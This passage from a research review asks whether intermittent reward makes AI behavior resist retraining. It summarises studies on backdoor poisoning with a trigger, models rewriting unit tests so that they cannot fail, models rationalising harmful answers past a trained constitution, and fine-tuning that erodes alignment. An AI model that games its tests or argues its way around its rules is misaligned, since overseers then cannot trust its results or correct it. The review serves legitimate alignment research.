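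None of 90 runs learned to switch early when early switching appeared in at most one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original training data. Reinforcement learning kept rewarding the familiar tool, which usually worked, and cut the other tool's already small probability by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. For the same number of attempts, larger groups made success less likely. Nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256.

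Their threshold of about 35 successful groups allows a rough estimate of how much saturation could delay learning a new action. With groups of eight, a policy that chooses the old action 90% of the time would need about 61 groups to produce 35 that contain the new action. At 99% it would need about 450, and at 99.99% about 44,000. The threshold is specific to their puzzles and training settings, so these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts for large models.

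With three or more actions, the policy can also settle on the wrong replacement. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, simulated actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which the policy initially chose 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Standard policy gradient first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape it. When a policy chooses the second-best action almost every time, its occasional choices of the worst action lower the average reward. The second-best action's reward is then above average, so training reinforces it further. In this state, the preference for the best action grows fastest only if the policy chooses it at least four times as often as the worst.

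Mei and Osband's remedy reduces the influence of rare actions that do worse than average. It escaped much faster in this simulation and sped up recovery in a neural network that classified images of digits. They also constructed a case in which the remedy fails because different situations share weights. During retraining, a model could abandon an unwanted behavior for a slightly better one and then take a long time to find the behavior its trainers wanted.

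Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning narrows the choices of real agents. *ENVS* (2026) sampled actions from computer-use agents in 54 situations held out of training, and found that an agent trained with online reinforcement learning chose from a narrower range of actions than its base model. *ENVS* argues that policy-gradient training cannot widen the range again without an entropy bonus. That seems too strong when reward moves to the other action, because the two-action policy must pass through 50%, where its choices are most varied, to make the switch. The narrowing would still make the switch slower to start. *Tracking Drift* (2026) also treats too little exploration as a cause of slow recovery after sudden changes, and proposes adjusting the entropy bonus as conditions change.

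### Retraining with examples

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of the new behavior, so the model doesn't have to discover it, and saturation slows learning much less. For the two-action policy, an example of the new action changes the preference by −αp, compared with an average of −αp(1 − p) for reinforcement learning. If the policy chooses the old action 99% of the time, supervised training starts 100 times faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs about 56 examples to reduce that probability to 50%, compared with 1,082 choices under reinforcement learning. Starting from 90%, it needs 31 examples, compared with 133 choices.

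Supervised training also tends to make a model forget more of what it already knows than reinforcement learning does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that, across several models and tasks, supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than GRPO. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same in language models and robot controllers when the two methods reached similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's responses on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original because it reweights responses that the model already produces.

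This is usually an advantage, but it could leave an unwanted behavior in place. If retraining rewards a better response in one kind of situation, reinforcement learning may make only the changes needed there and preserve the old response elsewhere. Neither study tested this with an unwanted behavior or varied the reliability of the original reward.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* gives a reason to doubt that supervised training solves the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, made agents more likely to repeat old actions in a new task. Over the course of 800 fine-tuning updates, agents generally paid less attention to the task description and more to their current surroundings. Reinforcement learning shifted attention in the same way in the one model tested. Either kind of training can teach a model to continue a familiar sequence instead of checking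 what the task requires.

### Policies that can see their own failures

A policy that can see its earlier failures can also give up on a task by inferring that reward is no longer available, without any change to its weights. How long it should continue depends on how often attempts normally succeed.

Suppose that 90% of tasks are solvable, and that each attempt at a solvable task succeeds with probability s. Success earns 1, and each attempt costs 0.02. After k failures, the probability that the task is solvable is

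0.9(1 − s)ᵏ / (0.9(1 − s)ᵏ + 0.1)

Another attempt is worthwhile as long as this probability times s is more than 0.02. Looking one step ahead is enough because each failure makes the next attempt less promising, so if one more attempt isn't worthwhile, a longer series won't be either.

If attempts at solvable tasks succeed half the time, the chance that the task is solvable falls to 3.4% after eight failures. Another attempt is then worth 0.017, so the policy should quit. If they succeed only 5% of the time, the policy should continue until it has failed 51 times:

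| Success rate on solvable tasks | Failures before quitting, cost 0.02 | Failures before quitting, cost 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 8 | 12 |
| 5% | 51 | 105 |
| 2% | Never starts | 218 |

Less frequent success generally makes the best policy more persistent, as in the PREE, until success is so rare that trying isn't worth the cost. The reason is the same as in change detection. If trying has no cost, quitting is never better than continuing, however unlikely success becomes. This supports the argument in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* that environments where stopping earns nothing can make a model persistent.

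Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues come closest to testing whether reinforcement learning teaches a rule like this. In their puzzles, models decide when to stop using a familiar tool and try another, with a step limit in place of a penalty. When the puzzle's rule changes 5% of the time, the best policy is to switch after two failures. Reinforcement learning lowered the probability the models put on the other tool after one failure from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%. When the puzzle's rule changes 30% of the time, it is best to switch after one failure, and the probability the models put on the other tool at that point rose from 67% to 84%.

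Reinforcement learning made these models more decisive, and made them more persistent only when persistence increased reward. It closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. But the agents could not quit, and a working tool was equally reliable in every puzzle, so the experiment did not test whether lower success rates in training produce longer persistence. The researchers also applied their measure to single decisions by a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that its post-training had made it more willing to switch after a failure. They could not train it further because it did not play whole games reliably enough.

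A penalty for each try would also change what happens when reward stops. Suppose a group of GRPO attempts faces an impossible task, and some give up after eight tries and others after 51. Without a penalty, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. With a penalty of 0.02 per try, the shorter attempts score −0.16 and the longer ones −1.02, so training favors quitting sooner. As long as the attempts differ in length, even a small penalty lets the algorithm reduce persistence when nothing succeeds.

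## Experiments on simulated reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can train a simulated agent on any reward schedule and then switch the reward off, so it should be easy to test for the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE). But most experiments that vary how often agents get rewards measure how quickly the agents learn or how well they perform at the end of training. A few other experiments measure whether a behavior persists after a change, but they don't vary how reliably that behavior had been rewarded.

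### Random deletion of rewards

The closest match to partial reinforcement is an experiment by Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated robots learn to hop, walk, run or reach for a target, and normally earn a reward at every step. The researchers gave each reward a 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% chance of being replaced with zero, to imitate a faulty sensor or a dropped signal. The same movement therefore earned its reward only some of the time.

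Deleting rewards at random doesn't change which behavior is best. If each reward is deleted with probability ε, the expected reward for every action is multiplied by 1 − ε, so the action with the highest expected reward stays the same. But the rewards become much noisier, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the reward and used its predictions in place of the actual rewards when the agent learned the value of each situation.

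They trained each agent for a million steps, with ten runs per setting, and compared its average reward over the last 100 episodes with the better of two standard methods. With 60% to 80% of rewards deleted, the remedy made little difference on average, from a 5% loss to a 4% gain. The average gain was 59% with 90% deleted and 105% with 95% deleted. (These percentages are relative to the gap between the better standard method and an agent that acts at random.)

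The experiment measured performance late in training and how much the remedy helped, not how much deleting rewards hurt. The rewards never stopped, so there was no extinction phase. Deleting all the rewards after training might not reveal much either, because policy-gradient methods like the one used here can leave a policy almost unchanged when no action earns a reward. A more informative test would start rewarding a different movement, such as running backward, and compare how long agents trained at each deletion rate take to switch.

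Whether reward is intermittent also depends on the unit of behavior. Suppose an attempt lasts 1,000 steps worth one point each, and each point has a 90% chance of being withheld. The attempt earns 100 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it nearly always earns between 80 and 120. Most steps go unrewarded, but the total for each attempt is quite dependable. A rat on a partial schedule in a runway, by contrast, finds no food at all on some runs. Deleting all the rewards from a random half of attempts would come closer to the rat's experience.

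*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) offers a set of small test environments with an adjustable "reward density", the fraction of possible sequences of situations that earn a reward. Unless the experimenter adds noise, those sequences earn the same reward every time, so lowering the density makes rewards harder to find but no less reliable. The researchers scored agents by the reward they earned in training, which again measures learning rather than persistence after training.

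### Sparse and dense reward when a path is blocked

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment in which a maze changes after children have explored it. The children, aged four to six, first explore the maze on a screen. Some have no goal, some have a goal with nothing along the way, and some have a goal with a trail of small rewards leading to it. They then have to find the goal again in the same place, and once more after the researchers block the best route.

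The researchers expected children and artificial agents to behave alike. Those with the trail would follow it straight to the goal and reach it faster the second time, but take longer once the route was blocked. Some agents might never find another route if they could not go back to exploring. On this hypothesis, dense reward produces more rigid behavior. Someone who treated sparse reward as a form of partial reinforcement would expect the opposite.

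For agents, all of this was a prediction. The experiment's results were preliminary and came only from children, who did explore less when they had a trail to follow. To the researchers' surprise, exploring less did not hurt the children's performance after the route was blocked.

Even if agents had taken longer, they might simply not have known another route. In a related experiment by Kosoy and colleagues, children first explored a maze freely and then looked for a goal in it. Those who had explored the most, up to 71% of the maze, needed 66 steps on average, while those who had explored only about 22% needed 95. An agent that has followed a single trail may give up on the blocked route immediately and still take a long time to find another. Counting its returns to the blocked route would measure persistence better than timing its arrival at the goal.

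Research on robots suggests that sparse reward may instead make learned behavior less robust. In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. Reinforcement learning often makes such policies less able to cope with a new camera angle or a more cluttered scene, and the researchers partly blame sparse rewards for encouraging reliance on superficial visual cues. Their method improved performance in changed scenes, but it combined denser rewards with extra spatial information and a new way of exploring, so the improvement can't be credited to the rewards alone. Coping with a new scene is also different from giving up a behavior that is no longer rewarded.

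### Switching between sparse and dense reward

Some researchers change the density of reward partway through training. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, took their inspiration from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. Their agents at first earned a reward only for reaching a goal, and later also earned one for getting closer to it. The added reward was

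F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ increases as the agent gets closer to the goal, s and s′ are the agent's situations before and after a move, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Moving closer earns a bonus and moving away loses it, so the bonuses largely cancel over a whole attempt. They therefore help the agent find the goal without changing which policy is best.

The researchers compared this order with the reverse order and with sparse or dense reward throughout. They tried switching after roughly one, two or three twelfths of training. The sparse-to-dense agents generally learned faster and performed better, including in mazes with wall textures they had not seen before. The clearest differences came from a simulated robot arm:

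| Reward for the robot arm | Final score | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, then dense (latest switch) | 94 | 0.61 |
| Dense throughout | 64 | 0.67 |
| Sparse throughout | 0 | 0.09 |
| Dense, then sparse (all three switch times) | 0 | 0.47 to 0.56 |

The last column concerns Park and colleagues' conclusion that moving from sparse to dense reward leads to the widest minima, which could seem relevant to persistence. Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize a quantity called the loss. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly in the worst direction, and it is low in a wide, flat minimum.

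Their figures support this only weakly. On the robot arm, the agents with the flattest networks never learned the task. In a simulated moon landing, the best sparse-to-dense agents had a sharpness of 7.5, compared with about 9 for most of the others, but the values varied by around 3 or 4 within each group. Sparse-to-dense agents that switched at a different time averaged 1,232.

Even stronger evidence of flat minima would not show that a behavior resists retraining. Flatness means that small changes to the weights do little harm to performance under the current reward. Retraining changes the reward, which changes the loss, and moves the weights in whatever direction the new reward favors. The switch in these experiments also did not train agents away from their original goal, since the goal was the same before and after.

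### Unequal skill and loss of the ability to learn

Agents trained on dense reward can still perform well after it becomes sparse, so the zeros in the last row of the table don't necessarily show a lack of persistence. In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a block using a dense reward, which they calculated from a camera's estimate of the block's position. The estimate was off by about 1.4 centimeters on average. They then switched to a sparse reward for touching the block, which did not depend on the estimate. Performance held up after the switch, and the arm ended with a success rate of 100%, compared with 95% when the reward was sparse throughout training. Each result came from three runs.

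The difference probably arose because the agents were not equally skilled when the reward changed. An arm that can already reach the block keeps earning the sparse reward. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the switch came within the first quarter of training, when the arm probably seldom reached its target, so its reward effectively stopped. The two experiments also used different arms and learning algorithms, so they don't isolate the effect of skill. An agent whose performance collapses after a change may simply have learned less beforehand.

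Researchers could avoid this problem by training every agent to the same success rate before changing the reward. But agents with infrequent or unreliable rewards usually need more training to reach that rate, and more training can make neural networks lose plasticity, meaning they become worse at learning anything new.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents tend to overfit to their early experience and neglect useful evidence that comes later. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved performance, both in Atari video games and in controlling simulated bodies, which suggests that the old learning was interfering with the new.

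Slow retraining has at least two possible causes. The old behavior may be hard to change, or the network may have become slow to learn in general. Suppose that agents trained with 50% reward take twice as long to adopt a new behavior as agents trained with 100% reward. If they also take twice as long to learn an unrelated task that doesn't compete with the old behavior, the reward schedule has probably affected their general ability to learn, and the slow retraining is little evidence that the old goal is more persistent. As another check, researchers could reset part of each network before retraining, although this might also remove some of the behavior they want to study.

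### Behaviors that outlast a distorted reward

Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did measure persistence after a change. (The paper appeared in July 2026 but carries a 2027 copyright date.) The agents moved around small grid worlds and learned by a policy-gradient method. Prasad distorted their training in seven ways and named the results after psychological disorders, while stressing that these are only analogies. Each agent then trained further, either with the distortion still in place or without it. There were five runs of each kind:

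| Distortion | Measure | Distortion kept | Distortion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty when no danger is in view ("mania") | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for returning to a checkpoint ("checking") | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for staying on a "drug" square ("addiction") | Time on the square | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cost for moving ("depression") | Share of actions that move forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
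| Penalty when danger is in view ("anxiety") | Choice of the better but riskier goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Shock on the short route ("post-traumatic stress") | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Heavy discounting of later rewards ("impulsivity") | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The behaviors in the first three rows disappeared once the distortion was gone. An agent that spends its time on the drug square immediately encounters the missing reward there, while the goal elsewhere still gives reward. This resembles extinction after continuous reinforcement, with another source of reward available. Giving the drug bonus at random on half the steps would have made the experiment a test of the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE).

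The avoidant behaviors mostly persisted. In the "anxiety" task, the better goal lay at the end of a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15% as much lay the same distance away along a safe route. Ordinary agents chose the better goal 73% of the time. Agents that had learned under the penalty for seeing danger always chose the lesser goal, and most still did so after the penalty was gone. Because those agents no longer entered the corridor, they could not discover that going down it had become worthwhile.

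Prasad then tried to retrain the agents. Adding a reward to the route they avoided failed because they never went there to collect it. A temporary penalty on the safe route, which faded to zero during training, worked. With the penalty gone, the agents still chose the better goal 93% of the time, and those in the shock experiment still used the short route 90% of the time.

Recovery appears to have been all or nothing within each run, judging by the averages and margins of error. The two figures of 0.20 for avoidant agents would result if one run in five recovered completely and the other four did not recover at all. The results after the temporary penalty fit 14 recoveries in 15 runs for "anxiety" and nine in ten for the shock. This pattern makes sense if recovery depends on whether an agent happens to try the avoided route often enough to learn from it.

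Loss of plasticity is also an unlikely explanation, because the same kind of agent recovered and learned the new behavior once it had the relevant experience. The obstacle resembles policy saturation.

This kind of persistence has a different cause from the PREE. A rat in extinction keeps getting evidence that the food has stopped, even if intermittent training has made each missing reward weaker evidence. The avoidant agent gets almost no evidence about the corridor. If it enters only once in 1,000 attempts, it will learn very little over those attempts, even if a single visit is highly informative.

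The two causes also call for different remedies. Exposing the agent to the new conditions should quickly correct a behavior that persists for lack of evidence, but should take longer to correct one that persists because failures were common in training. Prasad's experiment doesn't test the second case, because its penalties and shocks followed fixed rules and their reliability never varied.

The other two results are harder to interpret. Agents that had been penalized for moving recovered only partly, perhaps because an agent that hardly moves seldom reaches the goal. Agents trained to discount later rewards kept choosing the nearer, smaller one. But even agents without this distortion chose the nearer reward 46% of the time, so the task had no strong normal behavior for them to return to.

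Animals seem less prone to this kind of trap. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) notes that they keep exploring other options even when the rules of a task are stable, which is sensible if rewards sometimes move, and that they often pick up a new rule within a few trials. According to the paper, both behaviors are hard to reconcile with how neural networks in machine learning train and behave.

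### Extinction in deep networks

Deep networks can reproduce some features of extinction learning in animals. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann and colleagues, 2021), simulated agents learned from camera images to enter the left arm of a T-shaped maze for a large reward. The researchers then changed the color of the lighting and removed that reward. When they later restored the original lighting, the extinguished response returned, as it does in animals.

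The response returned in agents that could store 5,000 past experiences but not in agents limited to 150. Each agent used a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each possible action, and trained it repeatedly on the stored experiences. The larger memory let the network keep training on experiences from the first lighting while it learned something different under the second.

Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, found the same return in a more detailed maze. Their agents had 200 trials with a reward in the left arm under white light, then 200 trials without that reward under blue light. The habit of going left faded quickly under the blue light, returned when the light was white again, and then slowly faded. The habit did not return in this way when the light stayed white throughout.

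Both experiments had a real extinction phase, but the rewarded arm gave a reward every time during training. Neither these experiments nor Moskovitz and colleagues' lever task compared reward schedules, so none of them could show a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE).

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a deep-learning experiment that reproduces the effect. The simulations that show it, such as the agent by Redish and colleagues and the simulated fear circuit in *Uncertainty-Dependent Extinction of Fear Memory in an Amygdala-mPFC Neural Circuit Model*, were built to explain animal data.

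There is some reason to expect the reverse effect from an agent that learns by replaying its past. Suppose that the left arm pays 20 points on each of 200 visits and then stops paying, with no change in the lighting. Suppose also that the network learns the average reward over all the visits in its memory. After n visits without reward, that average is

20 × 200 / (200 + n)

If the agent stops going left when the average reward falls below 5, it stops after 600 unrewarded visits. If only half the training visits to the arm had been rewarded, the average would start at 10 and the agent would stop after 200. This illustration simplifies how these networks learn. The agents in the studies by Walther and colleagues and by Kappel and Cheng also saw only the current camera image, so they could not infer from a recent run of failures that the reward had stopped.

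An agent with a memory of its recent actions and rewards would be more likely to show a PREE. Comparing reward schedules on such agents in small environments would take little computing power. Rajan and colleagues report that a 20,000-step training run with a small network takes about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so 50 runs would take about half an hour.

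## Experiments on language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to vary how often reward follows a language model's behavior and then measure how much retraining it takes to change that behavior. Researchers have measured how long a trained behavior survives, but they varied something else, such as the number of examples or the timing of a penalty. Of the two closest experiments, one varied whether reward depended on the model's answers and measured later learning, and the other varied how densely and how often examples of a behavior appeared and measured how quickly the behavior faded.

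### Whether reward depends on the answer

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) borrows a design from research on learned helplessness. In the original experiments, two dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one could end them by pressing a panel. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on a game in which the model answers A or B twice in a row. Both copies in a pair received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers.

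In the better controlled of two experiments, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, so both copies of the model in each pair practiced the same ones. Each update used eight plays of the game, two of which contained the correct sequence, B then A. One copy was always rewarded for the two correct plays, and the other for two plays chosen at random. After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights and taught both copies a new task with three answers in a row. The copy with dependable rewards learned faster in all 16 pairs. On average, its accuracy rose 8.7 percentage points more over the first eight updates.

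The random rewards also went to wrong answers, so this isn't quite partial reinforcement. The correct sequence went unrewarded 75% of the time, and each wrong one was rewarded 25% of the time. By the measure from *Rate or Fate?*, J is 1 − 0.25 − 0.75, or 0, so the rewards carried no information about which answer was correct. A schedule that rewards half the correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.5. Schulz therefore compared the two ends of a scale, and ordinary intermittent reward lies between them.

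The other experiment included a reversed rule, which is closer to retraining. The copies chose their own answers. One copy earned a reward 90% of the time for B then A and 10% of the time for anything else, while its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then had to learn one of four sequences in a version of the game with new symbols. In the first eight pairs, the copies whose answers had affected their rewards learned all four sequences faster, by 3.3 to 5.4 points. When Schulz repeated the experiment from eight other starting models, the average advantage was 3.0 points, but on the reversed sequence it was 0.6, too small to distinguish from zero. Every copy had kept practicing that sequence in a second game, so it had less left to learn.

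Copies with no earlier reward training learned the new game about as fast as those trained on uninformative rewards. Dependable reward therefore seems to have sped up later learning, while random reward did little harm. Schulz suggests that the noisier the grader, the more slowly a model learns from its next round of training. That would make models trained on intermittent reward harder to retrain, as in the PREE, but for a different reason. They would be slower to learn anything new, whether or not it competed with the old behavior.

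There is no evidence yet for a graded effect, and the existing results come from small models playing artificial games. It's also unclear whether the advantage requires reward. Schulz notes that any training that consistently pushes a model's answers in one direction might produce it.

Researchers can also vary reward by introducing it later in training. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) describes experiments that trained Qwen and LLaMA models on math problems and on tasks that involve operating a graphical interface. Models that began without reward and received it later improved more than models that received it throughout. The researchers compare this with rats that learn a maze's layout while exploring it without food, as their behavior shows once food is added. Because the researchers measured performance, the result doesn't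 show whether an early unrewarded phase makes the eventual behavior harder to change.

### How often examples appear

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, came closest to the design of an extinction experiment. They used different mixtures of examples to implant a backdoor, a response that appears only after a particular trigger. Here, the model switched from English to German when it saw three made-up Latin words. They brought the backdoor to nearly the same strength with each mixture, then measured how quickly it faded.

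The researchers started from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The German examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that included them, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Once a model switched language almost every time the trigger appeared, they trained it on at least 1,700 batches of ordinary text.

The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on the mixture that had created it. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about whether denser or more frequent examples made the backdoor last longer. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when they were measured.

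In another run, the researchers used only five batches, made up entirely of poisoned examples, near the end of Pythia's original training. That backdoor declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training removed about the same amount. Extinction in animals has a similar long tail, where a strict stopping rule can exaggerate persistence. The backdoors did not survive when the researchers fine-tuned the model as an assistant, so persistence through more pretraining may be a poor predictor of persistence through a different kind of training.

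The mixtures varied how rare the poisoned examples were, but not how reliable they were, since German followed the trigger in every one. This is like varying the time between an animal's trials while still giving food on every trial. Making the examples unreliable would not reproduce intermittent reward either. A model that sees German after half the triggers and English after the rest learns to produce German about half the time, because supervised training teaches it to match the frequencies in its data. By contrast, if reward follows only half the switches to German, the best policy is still to switch every time, provided that staying in English earns nothing.

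### Elasticity and the return to earlier behavior

Before these experiments, Ji, Wang and colleagues argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward their earlier behavior. They called this elasticity.

In their first test, they saved three versions of a model at successive points in fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward), and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Training backward always produced a lower loss, which they took to mean that it was easier. The size of the difference varied widely. With Llama2-7B, for example, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward in one comparison, but 0.1719 and 0.1721 in another.

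The second test is more relevant to persistence. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior (either safe answers or positive movie reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more good examples started out better but declined faster. Their higher starting point can't explain this result, because they ended up worse than models with fewer good examples. In every model, the decline was steep at first and then leveled off. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

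Ji and colleagues explain elasticity with a theory of data compression. If further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset should change in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

change in fit ∝ 1 / size of dataset

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, further fine-tuning should change the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. This explains why a little fine-tuning can undo alignment while leaving most of what the model learned in pretraining. But it doesn't obviously explain why more alignment data led to a faster decline, since the formula implies that the model's fit to a larger alignment dataset should change less. The researchers argue that a heavily aligned model is further from its pretrained behavior and so returns to it more quickly.

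In the two-action policy, by contrast, more training always makes the old action slower to reverse, perhaps because that policy has no pretrained behavior to fall back on. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of supervised training, so their results don't show how the reliability of reward affects persistence.

A later test suggests that the pull toward pretrained behavior depends on which examples a model sees. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on 3,000 harmless examples from a single dataset. They compared a random selection with examples that called for the largest changes in the model's weights and examples that called for medium-sized ones. They then measured how often attacks on the model's safety training succeeded:

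| Fine-tuning examples | Successful attacks, Qwen | Successful attacks, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium-sized changes | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest changes | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples that called for the largest changes also left the models' outputs closest to those of the pretrained versions, as elasticity would predict. Many were questions with very short answers, which clashed with the models' tendency to answer at length. There is weaker evidence for the mechanism, which is that these examples pushed the weights back toward their pretrained values. The researchers found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41), all in the last layer.

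This complicates comparisons of persistence, because a behavior can look fragile or durable depending on the data researchers use to remove it. Using the same data for every model may not be enough, since an example that conflicts with one model's answers may agree with another's. The same retraining data could therefore affect two models differently if they were trained on different reward schedules.

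### Reward hacking that fades and returns

In reinforcement learning, an old behavior can disappear and come back as the alternatives become more or less rewarding. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports this in models learning to solve programming problems. Wu and Tang used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing all its tests. The models could also rewrite the tests, though nothing in the prompt suggested it.

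For roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs still failed the rewritten versions. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with lines that only printed a message and could not fail. All five runs of each model went through these three phases. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of problems and Llama on 78.9%.

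The models may have given up on one way of cheating and later discovered another, although this looks like an extinguished behavior coming back. The early attempts had seldom succeeded, and the later ones used a better method.

Wu and Tang also varied how much honest solutions contributed to learning. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. In a more controlled test, they capped the number of correct solutions that could affect each update, at values from 10 to 50. Both models abandoned honest solving sooner when the cap was lower.

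The cap is close to an intermittent schedule. If 40 of the 256 attempts in a step were correct and the cap was 10, only a quarter of the correct solutions would have counted. Under these conditions, the behavior that was reinforced less consistently persisted less. This is the reverse of a PREE, but both honest solving and cheating could still earn reward. Like the choices Hochman and Erev's participants made during training, this result doesn't show what would happen after the reward for the old behavior stopped.

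In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, applying a penalty for 50 steps had little effect on an established shortcut. When the same penalty was present from the start of training, the shortcut still formed, with the index reaching about 0.89, but the index then fell to about 0.67 within 150 steps. The penalty could therefore weaken a strong shortcut, at least one the model had learned under that penalty. Some of the apparent resistance in the 50-step test may have been slow change that a longer test would have detected. A penalty twice as large brought the index down to 0.48, compared with 0.91 without a penalty, so the measured persistence also depends on the size of the penalty.

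### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a trained character survives when reinforcement learning rewards the opposite behavior. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easier to see how much of the training lasted. The training used documents about the constitution, then example answers, then reinforcement learning with another model as the judge.

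The researchers next rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were disguised as math problems. On new requests of this kind, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers 8% of the time before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with character training reached 60% after 60 steps and roughly matched the original by 120. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts limited their rate to 65% at 120 steps.

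Character training thus slowed the change without preventing it. The rule against harm doesn't explain the delay, because a model whose constitution lacked that rule was slowed about as much. The behavior changed even though the models still represented the rules against it. In 92% of cases, the reasoning before a harmful answer included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b. One such argument was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon".

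The researchers also trained models in programming environments where cheating earned reward. Character training did not stop them from learning to cheat on similar tasks. On a different kind of task, such as writing a thank-you note scored by how many grateful words it contains, they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. The old character therefore looked fairly durable only on tasks unlike those used in retraining.

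Of the two arbitrary preferences, the one for certain cheeses mostly survived, while the one for America often weakened, even when the later training rewarded nothing opposed to it. Both came from the same character training, so the content of a behavior can affect its persistence even when the reward schedule is the same. One model and one character-training run per constitution are not enough to tell which kinds of content last.

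Khursheed and colleagues list mixed earlier results on whether trained character survives later training. For example, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning on other skills, but a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data erased some of the alignment that models had learned from documents. They suggest that character may last better when later training doesn't reward opposite traits.

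### Beneficial traits under pressure

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reported more durable effects. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They then tested persistence in two ways, which roughly correspond to behavior with fixed weights and resistance to retraining.

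Without changing the weights, the researchers added instructions that steered each model toward bad medical advice. On five health evaluations, the average score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell 26%, from 0.455 to about 0.336. A comparison model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning fell 64%, from 0.395 to 0.144. Instructions that encouraged careful medical advice helped both models about equally, which suggests that training on beneficial traits had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

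For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores dropped:

| Evaluation | Drop without reinforcement learning | Drop after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

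The fine-tuning targeted medical answers, which got much worse in both models. The models differed more in how far the damage spread to other behavior. More alignment training went with more resistance here, which doesn't fit the pattern Ji and colleagues found with supervised examples.

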